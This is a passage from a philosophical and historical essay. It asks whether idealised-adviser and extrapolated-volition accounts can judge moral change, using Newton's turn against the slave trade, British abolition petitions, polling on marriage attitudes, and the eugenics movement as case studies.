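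He explains some of the conditions using a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would ask for B if he knew more. If he thought faster, he would also notice easier ways to get what he wants. Then Fred decides to kill Steve. He says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he were more the person he wishes he were, he would be horrified by the plan, so the extrapolation leaves out the murder. The extrapolation also lets people influence one another as they develop, because nobody forms values alone. The AI acts only where the resulting wishes agree, and this depends on how strong the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity could cancel out a weak and confused one in 60%.

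Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation of a person "distant" if it would be hard to explain to that person today. He suggests that it should be easier for distant selves to forbid things than to demand them. If they valued cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody alive can understand, that might justify protecting cheesecake, but not filling people's lives with it. Later in the paper, he allows that this rule may not belong in the initial design.

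| Version | What is idealised | What is held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Railton | Information and the choice of means | The person's constitution and circumstances |
| Lewis | Imaginative acquaintance | The person's dispositions to value things |
| Smith | Beliefs, and the coherence of desires | The circumstances in which the person must act |
| Rawls | The fit between principles and judgements | Only the starting point, and no single judgement |
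| Yudkowsky | Knowledge, thinking, character and shared development | The people now alive, and their wishes about how to extrapolate them |

The collective version is meant partly to discover moral errors that seem as normal to us as slavery once did, which makes its result hard to check. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. But he notes that even most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, so a judge from 1800 might have vetoed our world because of one of its improvements. Having no judge, however, would mean trusting an untested design.

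### Could one adviser know every life?

To compare the lives open to Anna, an adviser would have to know what each is like. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view that takes in all the points of view a person would have in her different possible lives, and she doubts that anyone could occupy it. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains why. Someone can try liquorice and then peach ice cream without becoming a different person in between, but it takes one kind of person to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others and another kind to appreciate a life of determined obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so adaptable that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

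Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how the adviser would get her knowledge. If she lives the lives one after another and has already been a film star, she cannot find out what it is like to spend seventy years in a village without ever wondering about anywhere else. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, remembering the village alongside a thousand other lives is still very different from having lived there, and so many memories might drive her mad. Her opinions would also change over time, so we would need to choose which moment's opinions to follow. And after experiencing near-perfection, she might decide that ordinary Anna would be better off dead, much as some people feel about life after severe brain damage.

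Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that idealisation removes limits that help shape how we value things. For instance, someone with unlimited time may not understand why a dying man cares so much about one more summer.

Defenders of the adviser have several replies. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, gwern describes Stephen Campbell's suggestion that she could compare lives in pairs and produce a rough ranking, as people do with ice cream. Anton Tupa argues that she could judge a life from facts about it without having lived it. gwern thinks the objections depend on the assumption that the adviser must never be wrong, which no way of making moral decisions could satisfy. crazy88 suggests a parliament of many versions of the person, who would vote and bargain, so that none would have to remember everything.

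These replies work well if the adviser is a guide to what makes a life good, because a guide can be useful and still make mistakes. But if her approval is itself what makes a life good, they work badly, since there is then nothing for her to be roughly right about. crazy88 draws much the same distinction and thinks Yudkowsky needs only a guide.

Rosati also asks why Anna should listen. Suppose a woman likes telling her friends their faults and has little empathy. An adviser would need empathy to understand how the friends feel, and would probably tell her to stop. But she may have no reason to take that advice, just as, in Norlin's comparison, a woman who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among her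 motivations, so if the blunt woman would like to be kinder, she already has a reason to take the advice. This is a good reply in her case, but it doesn't give a reason to someone who has no such ideal.

### Who chooses the conditions?

Richard Brandt hoped to specify the ideal conditions without relying on any values. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt proposed a "cognitive psychotherapy" in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the scientific facts and logic that could affect her desires. In Brandt's view, whatever she still wants afterwards is rational to want.

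Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in different ways, with different effects on what a person wants. Anna could learn about the slaughterhouse from a film, a table of figures or a butcher's memoir. All three might be accurate and vivid, yet only the film might make her care about animals. Saying that the film gives the suffering its proper weight would be a judgement about how much suffering matters, and Brandt wanted to avoid such judgements.

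It is also unclear why someone who rejects independent moral facts should appeal to an idealised version of a person at all. David Enoch pointed out in 2005 that we have a reason to keep a watch in good order because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and the battery would not matter. Likewise, a moral realist has an obvious reason to want better conditions for moral judgement, but someone who thinks our attitudes create moral truth needs a different reason.

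Carlsmith examines the problem from the point of view of people who do not believe in independent moral facts. If a machine had a goal written in one place, such as making paperclips, we could make it cleverer and check that the goal had stayed the same. But human values are tangled, and idealisation is supposed to make them definite. What a person's values are therefore depends on the procedure used to idealise them, so we can't require that procedure to leave the values intact.

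Joe imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This enlarged Joe admits that the patterns are not exactly happiness and are probably not conscious. The real Joe could choose a world of happy puppies instead. It is hard to say whether the enlarged Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong, and the real Joe can't settle the question by pointing out that he would agree if his own brain were enlarged in the same way. A less extreme example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel has to decide whether his idealised self would read it.

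Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the procedure for idealising a person. The first relies on the facts alone, so the right procedure is whatever gives the person full information. But knowing everything about suits and drowning children wouldn't tell Giovanni which of his beliefs to drop. The second relies on the person's present wishes. Many people have no settled wishes about the matter, and someone who wants to fix his opinions now and never hear another argument would get exactly that. The third is to use whatever procedure the idealised person would choose. This is circular, like holding a vote on voting systems and requiring everyone to use the best system in that vote. The person would probably approve of the procedure afterwards, but Elsa also approves of her cult, so approval doesn't show that the procedure was right.

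Making the procedure longer doesn't help. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought for a thousand years, he would still wonder why he had not asked for a hundred copies and a billion years.

### The same two arguments in a different order

Even if we agreed on a procedure, its result could depend on the order in which a person met the arguments. Suppose Nora starts with two beliefs:

1. Her firm reactions to particular cases are reliable.
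2. The right act is always the one that helps people most.

The surgeon argument goes as follows. Nora's second belief implies that a surgeon should secretly kill a healthy visitor if the visitor's organs would save five patients. Nora's firm reaction is that this would be wrong. Her firm reactions are reliable, so the second belief is false.

In the distance argument, Nora could save a child dying abroad for the price of a coat. Her firm reaction is that ignoring him is nowhere near as bad as walking past a child drowning in front of her. But helping either child does the same amount of good, so by her second belief the reaction is mistaken. The mistake is serious because it could lead to so many deaths, and she concludes that her firm reactions are not reliable after all.

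Two copies of Nora could hear the same arguments in a different order and reach different views. The first copy hears the surgeon argument on Monday and gives up the second belief. The distance argument doesn't persuade her on Tuesday, because it relies on a principle she no longer accepts. The second copy hears the distance argument on Monday and stops trusting her reactions. The surgeon argument appeals to one of those reactions, so when she hears it on Tuesday, she decides that the surgeon should go ahead. The first copy spends her savings on her sister, and the second sends hers abroad. Both know the same facts, and neither contradicts herself. Each approves of how she reached her view and thinks the other was persuaded by an argument with a false premise.

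A defender of idealisation can fairly reply that an ideal reasoner would hear both arguments before giving anything up. She would then notice that they have the same logical core, which is that the two beliefs can't both be true. Suppose Nora is 60% confident in the first belief and 50% confident in the second, and treats them as independent. Before hearing any arguments she gives these probabilities:

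both true: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

only the first: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

only the second: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

neither: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

Each argument rules out the possibility that both beliefs are true. Dividing the probabilities of the other three possibilities by their total of 0.7 gives about 43% for only the first belief being true, 29% for only the second and 29% for neither. She gets these figures whichever argument she hears first, so the order no longer matters.

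This works for a reasoner who starts with definite degrees of confidence and changes them only in this way. But the answer now depends on the 60% and the 50%. Carlsmith suspects that people's choices about how to reflect might vary with the weather or what they ate for breakfast, and Nora's confidence might too. If there are no moral facts, it is also unclear what she is 60% confident of. Real arguments also change how much people trust different kinds of reasoning. After a month of thinking about surgeons, Nora may be slightly suspicious of every general principle. She could go back to the confidence she had before Monday, but she would need a reason to think she judged better then.

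### If the paths do not meet

If moral realism is true and careful reasoning tends to find the moral facts, the two Noras should eventually agree, and one of them will learn that she was wrong. The ideal adviser would then be like Enoch's watch when it is working. But people who are still reflecting can't tell whether they will eventually agree, and agreement would not prove that they had found the truth. Carlsmith imagines a mistaken idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information. Consistency doesn't seem to force agreement either, since we can imagine a perfectly consistent person who wants only other people's suffering.

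One argument for betting that all careful reflection leads to the same place is that a person who sticks to her present views misses out if it does, and seems to lose nothing by reflecting if it doesn't. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that only people with unsettled values have nothing to lose in the second case. Someone with a conviction worth fighting for could lose it to a procedure that might just as easily have ended somewhere else.

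A more modest approach relies only on the conclusions that most paths of reflection lead to. Carlsmith thinks his possible idealised selves might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that either would be a mistake for him. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky similarly describes combining all the reflective equilibria that humanity might reach and looking for what has the most coherent support among them. If 98 out of a hundred idealised Noras condemned torture for fun and 55 condemned the surgeon, Nora could rely on the first verdict and treat the second question as open.

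Choosing the hundred starting points is difficult. If we idealised a South Carolina slaveholder of the 1820s from a hundred points in his own life, the idealised versions might agree only because they shared an upbringing. The collective version does better because it would also include the people he enslaved, but it still has to start from some list of who counts. Yudkowsky would start with the human beings now alive and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to add chimpanzees, which favours humans.

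Carlsmith concludes that idealisation is partly a choice. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. What someone would want under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide what to do about it. Carlsmith treats his imagined selves as advisers. He trusts one who has seen more of the world but thinks much as he does, and trusts the others less the harder they are to understand. Yudkowsky similarly gives less weight to distant extrapolations.

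Using an imaginary adviser this way seems sensible, but it weakens her authority to judge which changes are right. If Carlsmith's friend may reject an idealised self who resembles Voldemort, a slaveholder may also reject an idealised self who has become an abolitionist.

### What the slaveholder could learn

An adviser could still correct many views that rest on factual mistakes. If the slaveholder defends slavery because he believes that the people he enslaves are content, or that they could not support themselves if they were free, a better-informed version of him would have to abandon that defence. The same is true of Elsa if she stays in the cult because its leaders told her that her family never tried to find her. In such cases the view conflicts with the person's own values, and nobody needs to settle which idealisation is right, because almost any reasonable procedure would remove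 the false belief.

But a slaveholder with no false beliefs might still not care what happens to the people he enslaves. Like the Anna who always knew that animals suffer, he might not change his mind whatever further facts he learned. A very vivid film or a year as a slave might change it, but we would have to argue that this was the right sort of experience for him to have. He could ask why his adviser should not spend the year as a plantation owner instead.

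Requiring his views to be consistent helps only slightly more. Suppose he thinks that no one may sell another person's children, yet he sells the children of the people he enslaves and admits that he can find no relevant difference between those children and his own. An adviser could show him the inconsistency, but he could resolve it either by giving up the trade or by conceding that his own children could rightfully be sold by a stronger man.

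## How have moral views changed in history, and what changed them?

Experiencing slavery may not be enough to change a person's mind about it. In the 1740s John Newton, an English sailor in his early twenties, spent about eighteen months among white slave dealers on the coast of West Africa, where he was "in effect, though without the name, a Captive and a Slave", as he wrote in *Thoughts Upon the African Slave Trade* (1788). Soon after he got home, he went back to the same coast to buy slaves, first as a ship's mate and then as a captain.

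### John Newton's change of mind

The dates in John Newton's own writings and in Rouse's *John Newton (1725–1807)* do not fit the popular story, in which he found God in a storm, gave up the slave trade, wrote "Amazing Grace" and joined the abolitionists.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1745–48 | Newton first sees the African coast, lives there as a virtual captive, and turns to Christianity on the stormy voyage home |
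| 1748–49 | He sails as mate of a slave ship |
| 1750–54 | He commands three slaving voyages |
| November 1754 | He has a fit two days before sailing on a fourth, and resigns |
| 1755 | He takes a customs post in Liverpool |
| 1764 | The Church of England ordains him, and he publishes the story of his life |
| 1788 | He condemns the trade in print and gives evidence to the Privy Council |
| 1790 | He gives evidence to a committee of the House of Commons |
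| 1807 | Parliament abolishes the trade in March, and he dies in December |

Newton did nearly all of his slave trading after the storm, and he didn't leave the trade for reasons of conscience. According to his own account, reprinted in *Memoirs of the Rev. J. Newton*, his doctors thought it unsafe for him to sail. He was then unsure of his future for some time, because business on the African coast was poor that year and his friends did not want to fit out another ship until his old one returned. He got the customs post without seeking it. If trade had been brisker, he might well have made a fourth voyage.

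He also knew most of the relevant facts at the time. According to his journal, the ship on which he sailed as mate left Africa with 218 slaves, and the crew buried 62 of them, more than a quarter, before reaching South Carolina. He had seen captains use whips and thumbscrews. In 1788 he used these facts as evidence against the trade, but he wrote of his years at sea, "I never had a scruple upon this head at the time". So he resembles the Anna who always knew that animals suffer, although he was not quite indifferent, and tried to treat his captives as humanely as his safety allowed. He thought of himself as a kind of gaoler, was sometimes shocked by the chains, and prayed for "a more humane calling", but he believed the trade was the work God had given him.

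It is hard to say when Newton came to think the slave trade wrong. Coffey (2022), in *‘I was an Eye-witness’*, argues that Newton probably wrote an anonymous confession by a Liverpool slave trader, which the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet printed in 1762. If so, Newton had changed his mind within about eight years of leaving the sea and then kept quiet in public for a quarter of a century. The evidence includes similarities of style and strong links between the confession and the records of Newton's voyage as mate, according to a museum volunteer's report, Martin's *A lecture by Professor John Coffey*. But in the autobiography he finished in February 1763, Newton still called slave trading a genteel and usually profitable employment. That doesn't refute Coffey, since Newton was looking for a bishop to ordain him and had reasons to be discreet, but it is an odd tone for someone who had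 just confessed.

Whichever date is right, the process looks fairly acceptable. Nobody drugged or threatened Newton, and he had decades to reconsider. As a curate in Olney, he met Moravians who worked among slaves in the West Indies, and in 1772 he welcomed a visit from James Albert Ukawsaw Gronniosaw, a former slave who had written his autobiography. But Newton did not start the process himself. He later blamed his blindness on "custom, example, and interest", and his illness removed all three by taking him away from the ships, the other captains and the money. He could probably think more clearly afterwards.

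Newton believed that the captain he was in 1752 would have endorsed the change. He thought he would have left the trade sooner if he had considered it wrong, and added that no friend had ever suggested it was. But he was writing more than thirty years later, and he warned readers that his memory might have mixed what he saw with what he only heard. The earlier memoir confirms that he had no scruples as a captain, but not that he would have listened to someone who did. The title page of the 1788 pamphlet carries the golden rule. Newton had read the Bible repeatedly as a captain, so he must have known the rule well and would certainly have said he accepted it. Whether he would have endorsed abolition depends on how much further reasoning we imagine him doing, and he had shown no sign of doing it himself.

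### Petitions and votes

Newton's testimony mattered because a campaign was ready to use it. The Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade, founded in London in May 1787, bought up the unsold copies of his pamphlet, ordered 3,000 more and sent one to every member of both Houses of Parliament. UK Parliament's *Wilberforce makes the case* describes how the prime minister, William Pitt, had asked his friend William Wilberforce to speak for the campaign in the Commons.

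The campaigners also sought public support. New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007) describes their medallions of a kneeling slave asking "Am I Not A Man And A Brother?", a boycott of sugar, and a pamphlet that sold about 70,000 copies in four months. It also reports 183 petitions to Parliament by the end of 1788, though other counts for that year are nearer 100. Manchester's petition had 10,639 signatures, more than a fifth of the town's population, according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*. Planters, merchants and shipowners sent their own petitions.

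In 1791 the Commons rejected a bill to abolish the slave trade by 163 votes to 88, according to It Wisnae Us's *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*. The campaigners responded with a much larger round of petitions. William Dickson, a Scot living in London, toured Scotland for three months on behalf of the London committee, and Thomas Clarkson, who covered some 35,000 miles in these years, toured much of the rest of Britain. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, 185 of them from Scotland, by the National Library of Scotland's count. About 400,000 people signed them, according to Oldfield's *Popular politics and British anti-slavery* (1998). Great Britain then had roughly ten million inhabitants, including children, and most adults could not vote. UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* notes that for many of them a petition was a rare chance to address Parliament.

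The Commons voted for abolition that spring, but only after Henry Dundas, the home secretary, had added the word "gradually". Historians disagree about whether this saved the motion or undermined it. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls him a "great delayer". The House of Lords then let the matter drop, and war with revolutionary France made popular movements look dangerous. When 8,000 people in Sheffield petitioned against the trade in 1793, the size of the petition may have alarmed ministers more than it persuaded them. Parliament finally banned the trade in 1807. An 1833 act ended slavery in most of the empire and gave £20 million to the owners, but nothing to the people they had enslaved.

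A signature on a petition shows what someone wanted Parliament to do but not why. Newton's pamphlet opens with the deaths of British sailors and only later turns to the Africans. He guessed that about 8,000 seamen a year sailed in the trade and that a fifth of them never came back. A reader who had never cared about Africans could sign for the sailors' sake without any change in his fundamental preferences. The campaigners thought about this kind of appeal. When Wilberforce asked Newton in October 1787 how to win support, Newton called it a question of great importance how far they might accommodate other people's prejudices in order to use those people's influence.

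People also sign petitions because their neighbours do. In *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, Huzzey traces how the cause grew in Plymouth through a growing variety of religious, political, cultural and economic institutions. Some of the 400,000 signers probably had a deep change of heart, some had always disliked the trade and now had a way to say so, and others signed because they felt pressure from their minister.

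### Did abolition have to happen?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams came close to arguing that economic change would have ended slavery sooner or later, and that campaigners only affected the date. He argued that the sugar colonies declined after the American Revolution, and that Britain gave up the slave trade once its industrialists had little use for it. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade was still profitable when Parliament abolished it, so Britain acted against its own economic interest. He credited abolition to a new kind of popular politics. Later estimates tend to support Drescher on the cost. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape calculated in 1999 that suppressing the trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income each year for sixty years. Williams's defenders can say that particular industries still gained, but self-interest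 alone does not easily explain an expense of that size.

Even if moral conviction drove British abolition, it might have succeeded only by luck. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown points out that many people in Britain had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it, and asks why some of them organised in the 1780s. He argues that the American Revolution turned slavery into a test of national virtue. Britons mocked Americans for complaining of tyranny while owning slaves, but Britain ran the largest slave trade in the world, and opposing the trade became a way to win moral prestige. If the dispute with the colonies had ended peacefully, the planters of Virginia and Jamaica would have remained in one empire, with a much stronger lobby against abolition.

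The philosopher William MacAskill builds on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Abolition is his main example of moral progress, as Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* notes. He argues that abolition was contingent, meaning it could easily have failed to happen, and that a world with modern technology could realistically have had legal slavery. Slavery had existed in most large societies for thousands of years without a lasting movement to abolish it everywhere. The Netherlands was rich and commercial, like Britain, but it had no comparable popular campaign and kept slavery in its American colonies until 1863. Britain also used treaties, bribes and its navy to push other countries into abolition, so we can't treat each country's abolition as separate evidence that it was inevitable.

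Enslaved people knew that slavery was wrong without a campaign to tell them. In 1791 they revolted in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, and in 1804 they founded Haiti, three years before Britain banned the slave trade. *Moral change* (Heng, 2024) cites Elizabeth Anderson's argument that Britain and France did not lead the way in ending slavery, since Haiti and others ended it earlier than many Western countries. Anderson has also argued that people who profit from a practice are seldom moved by moral argument alone, and that petitions, boycotts and revolts force them to take the other side's claims seriously. On her account, abolition had more than one source, so it depended less on chance.

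But slaves had been rebelling since antiquity, and the Haitian revolt is the only one that founded a lasting state. Napoleon restored slavery in Guadeloupe only eight years after France had abolished it. MacAskill's claim is therefore persuasive about timing, since abolition could have come generations later if a few events had gone differently. It is much more speculative about whether slavery would still be legal today, because historians can study only the history that happened, and two more centuries would have brought many more chances to end slavery.

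### Changed minds or new people

There were no opinion polls in Britain in 1792, but for more recent changes, surveys can show whether individuals changed their minds or new people took their place. The second process, called cohort replacement, shifts the average view even if nobody changes their mind, because older generations die and younger ones with different views grow up.

Take an invented town with 1,000 adults, of whom 300 support some reform. Over twenty years the 300 oldest die, and only 30 of them were supporters. Another 300 people come of age, of whom 210 are supporters. If the 700 survivors have all kept their opinions, the town now has 300 − 30 + 210 = 480 supporters, or 48%. Suppose a new survey finds 60%. Support has risen by 30 points, of which 18 came from replacement and 12 from survivors who changed their minds. (This is a net figure. If 150 people moved towards the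 reform and 30 moved away, the result would be the same.)

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans about marriage between Black and white people since 1958, when 4% approved. In 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down the last state bans, approval was still only 20%. It reached 48% in 1991 and 94% in 2021, the last time Gallup asked. Gallup first asked about same-sex marriage in 1996, when 27% thought the law should recognise it. Support reached 60% in 2015, peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023, and stood at 68% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 55% in 2021 to 41% in 2025. Too few people die in four years for deaths to explain much of that fall, though some people may have switched parties.

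Cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people reach adulthood, could account for most of the rise in approval of interracial marriage. The youngest people in Gallup's 1958 survey were at least 80 by 2021. Replacement can't account for all of the rise, because approval went from 48% to 64% between 1991 and 1997, which is too fast for replacement alone. Glenn Firebaugh and Kenneth Davis studied white Americans' racial prejudice between 1972 and 1984, including their views on intermarriage, and found that it declined both through replacement and because people changed their minds.

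Replacement alone can't explain same-sex marriage. Of the adults alive in 2015, roughly a third had been under 18 in 1996. Even if every one of them supported it, and the rest still supported it at the old rate of 27%, the total would have been

⅓ × 100% + ⅔ × 27% ≈ 51%

which is well short of 60%. The survivors of the 1996 population were younger than the people who had died, and so a little more favourable to begin with, but not by nearly enough to close the gap. Dawn Michelle Baunach split the change more precisely, using the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. She attributed about two-thirds of the rise in support between 1988 and 2006 to people changing their minds and about one-third to replacement.

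### How often do adults change their views?

That makes same-sex marriage rather unusual. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) studied 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour that the General Social Survey asked the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. People's answers changed a good deal, but a different answer may only reflect a bad mood or a careless reading of the question.

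Kiley and Vaisey used the order of people's answers to separate such noise from real change. Suppose Beth says yes in 2006 and no in 2008, while Carl says no and then yes. If people update their views, Carl is more likely than Beth to say yes in 2010, because his latest answer reflects what he now thinks. But if each has a settled view and answers somewhat erratically, the older answer is as good a guide as the newer one, so Beth and Carl are equally likely to say yes. For most questions, the results were closer to the second pattern. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults, and on public behaviour and high-profile issues.

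Three interviews over four years can't reveal a change that takes thirty years, and Newton's views might have looked settled in any four-year stretch of his life. Nicholas Danigelis, Melissa Hardy and Stephen Cutler found in 2007 that the attitudes of Americans over 60 had also shifted over the previous decades, more often towards tolerance than away from it. Still, if most adults' views are fairly settled, a society changes its morality largely by raising children who think differently, and longer lives would slow that change.

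Many adults probably came to support same-sex marriage partly because they knew someone gay. Gay people grow up in every kind of family, and as more of them came out, many opponents discovered that they already loved someone who was gay. White people in segregated suburbs had no similar way to discover that a close relative was Black. In a 2013 Pew survey, 28% of supporters of same-sex marriage said they had changed their minds, and about a third of these said the reason was that they knew someone gay. People's explanations of their own opinions are not very reliable, but Daniel DellaPosta found better evidence in 2018. Among people interviewed repeatedly, those who had a gay acquaintance at the start became more favourable to same-sex marriage over the next four years than those who did not.

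Opposition to same-sex marriage may also have been easier to dislodge than opposition to interracial marriage. Bans on interracial marriage supported a system of segregated schools, neighbourhoods and inheritance, so a white Southerner who gave up his objection in 1960 would have had to reconsider much else. In the 1990s many Americans had never thought much about same-sex marriage, and they may have had fewer related beliefs to reconsider. This explanation is more speculative, since many religious opponents did tie same-sex marriage to their other beliefs about the family.

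The comparison is limited because one series covers 63 years and the other 29, and replacement accounts for more of a change that takes longer. The questions also differ, since people can disapprove of a marriage and still accept that it should be legal.

### When reformers were wrong

Most readers will welcome these changes, just as many educated people in the early twentieth century welcomed eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Supporters included conservatives and outright racists, but also feminists, socialists, public-health doctors and founders of welfare states. They thought eugenics would reduce poverty and disease, and that sentiment and superstition stood in the way. In Sweden, Alva and Gunnar Myrdal argued in the same book for generous help to families and for sterilising the "unfit".

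Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and more than thirty American states eventually had one. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Surgeons sterilised more than 60,000 Americans under such laws, about 20,000 of them in California. Swedish doctors carried out about 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975, many of them under pressure from the authorities. Nazi Germany passed its law in 1933, drawing on American models, and sterilised about 400,000 people. In a 1937 poll for *Fortune* magazine, about two-thirds of Americans favoured sterilising "mental defectives". John Maynard Keynes still called eugenics the most important branch of sociology in 1946.

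If the reformers of the 1930s had been able to make their moral views permanent, they would have locked in compulsory sterilisation along with votes for women and the ban on child labour. They had no way of telling that sterilisation was unlike the other two, because similar people had promoted all three, using similar arguments against many of the same opponents.

Some of the objections to eugenics came from people whom the reformers considered backward. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, and the only judge to dissent in the Virginia case was a Catholic. In Britain, the MP Josiah Wedgwood had opposed an earlier law for detaining the "feeble-minded" on the grounds of individual liberty. The Commons rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89. On this question, people who stuck to an old principle judged better than many who followed the best-informed opinion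 of their day.

The best-informed people were also wrong about some of the facts. In the Virginia case, officials said that a young woman, Carrie Buck, was feeble-minded, and that her mother and baby daughter were too. The daughter later made the honour roll at school. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Buck's own lawyer had been a director of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and that he had called no witnesses for her.

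Even on the eugenicists' own assumptions, the policy would hardly have worked. Many of them thought that feeble-mindedness was inherited and appeared only in people with two copies of a harmful gene. In 1917 the geneticist Reginald Punnett pointed out that most copies would then be in healthy people, whom nobody proposed to sterilise. Let *q* be the share of all copies of the gene that are harmful. If people pair at random, a fraction *q*² of them have the condition. If none of those people ever has children, then after *n* generations *q* falls to

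*q* / (1 + *nq*)

Suppose the condition affects one person in 100, so that *q* is 0.1. For the condition to affect only one in 1,000, *q* must fall to about 0.032. That would take about 22 generations (1/0.032 − 1/0.1), or more than five centuries, of sterilising everyone affected. Some eugenicists disputed the assumptions or replied that slow progress was better than none, and the movement continued. A better-informed eugenicist might have been less hopeful, but he would not have learned from the facts alone that Carrie Buck had a right to decide whether to have children.

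### Would the tests have sorted these changes correctly?

Edith, an invented social worker in 1920s Virginia, visits poor families for ten years and is distressed by what she sees. She goes to lectures on heredity, reads the critics, argues with a priest, and gradually comes to support sterilisation. She is glad of her new view and could have turned back at any point. Her younger self, who wanted above all to reduce suffering, would have been proud of her. She therefore passes Frankfurt's test and both of Christman's, and she does better on self-determination than Newton, whose change began with a fit. A rule against deception would not exclude her change of view either, because her teachers believed what they taught.

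A father who disapproves of homosexuality might come to accept it after his son comes out. Like Peter, who came to respect his black colleagues, he would have resisted the change if he had seen it coming. His new acceptance therefore fails Christman's 1991 conditions, even though he has become a better father by most people's standards.

The tests are even less useful for judging cohort replacement. Many of the 96% of Americans who did not approve of interracial marriage in 1958 died without ever approving of it. Their grandchildren never held the old view, so there was no change in any one person to assess. We could ask whether the grandchildren's upbringing left them able to question what they learned, but children raised to accept eugenics might have passed that test too. If we instead required a society's earlier members to endorse its later values, this change would fail.

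Force also helped end slavery. The rebels of Saint-Domingue burned plantations, and Parliament overruled the West Indian planters and then compensated them. Neither action can fail a test of how people acquire their values, because both changed what slaveholders could do, whatever they still believed. But the end of slavery also changed what the next generation saw as normal, and nobody asked the planters to consent to that change.

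We also can't sort good changes from bad by the kind of motive behind them. Kwame Anthony Appiah, whose work Heng summarises, argues that concern for honour helped end duelling, Atlantic slavery and the binding of girls' feet in China. But he also recognises that some men in Pakistan give honour as a reason for killing female relatives.

One difference between abolition and eugenics is whether the people affected were heard. In the 1780s Olaudah Equiano and other former slaves wrote books and spoke to audiences who were still making up their minds. Carrie Buck's own lawyer worked for the side that wanted her sterilised. If Edith had spent an afternoon listening to women who had already been sterilised, she might have noticed something that her lectures left out. A test of whether the people affected got a hearing would therefore count against eugenics. The test is incomplete, since Parliament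 also heard the planters at great length, animals such as chickens can't testify, and Edith could have listened politely and still thought the women too feeble-minded to judge.

Sterilisation laws ended in most places because people who objected to them could still campaign, sue and vote. Virginia repealed its law in 1974, fifty years after passing it, when Carrie Buck, who had been sterilised under it, was 67.

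## What makes a moral change progress, and could present-day morality be badly wrong?

Most people today would call the repeal of Virginia's sterilisation law moral progress. A sceptic can answer that people would call the outcome progress whichever side had won. If the law had stayed in force, they would have grown up with it and been taught at school that earlier generations had overcome a superstitious fear of sterilisation.

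### Why every society seems to have improved

According to the sceptic, people judge the past by their present values, so an earlier society looks better to them the more it resembles their own. This would happen even if values changed at random. Imagine a society that has a yes-or-no view on each of a great many moral questions. Once a century, a lottery picks a tenth of these views and reverses them, and it may reverse some of them back later on. On average, the share of views from *k* centuries ago that match today's is

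(1 + 0.8ᵏ) / 2

which gives these figures:

| Centuries before the present | Views that match today's |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0 | 100% |

Historians in this society would describe a thousand years of moral progress that sped up towards the end. But the lottery has no direction, and a visitor from the start of those thousand years would see them as a decline. A hundred years from now, people will think today's population was wrong about a tenth of all moral questions and be pleased to have corrected those mistakes.

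People argue, campaign and learn new facts, so real moral change is not random. Some of it may still be value drift, meaning gradual change that nobody chose and that earlier people might have rejected. People would feel that their society had improved whether or not its values had drifted, so the feeling is no evidence against drift. To answer the sceptic, we need a criterion of progress other than similarity to present-day morality.

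### Getting closer to the truth

Moral realists count a change as progress if it brings people's moral views or practices closer to the moral truth. The weakness of this criterion is that people, like Anna, can only check a change against their present beliefs about what the truth is.

Some realists treat convergence as indirect evidence of moral facts. Societies that drifted at random would move apart, so if societies with different histories come to agree that slavery is wrong, perhaps they have all discovered the same fact. But conquest and imitation also produce agreement. Britain, for example, used its navy to spread abolition. Sauer rejects the argument for a different reason in *Moral Teleology*. He thinks there is strong evidence that societies have always shared their basic values, so there was never a great initial disagreement for the discovery of moral facts to resolve.

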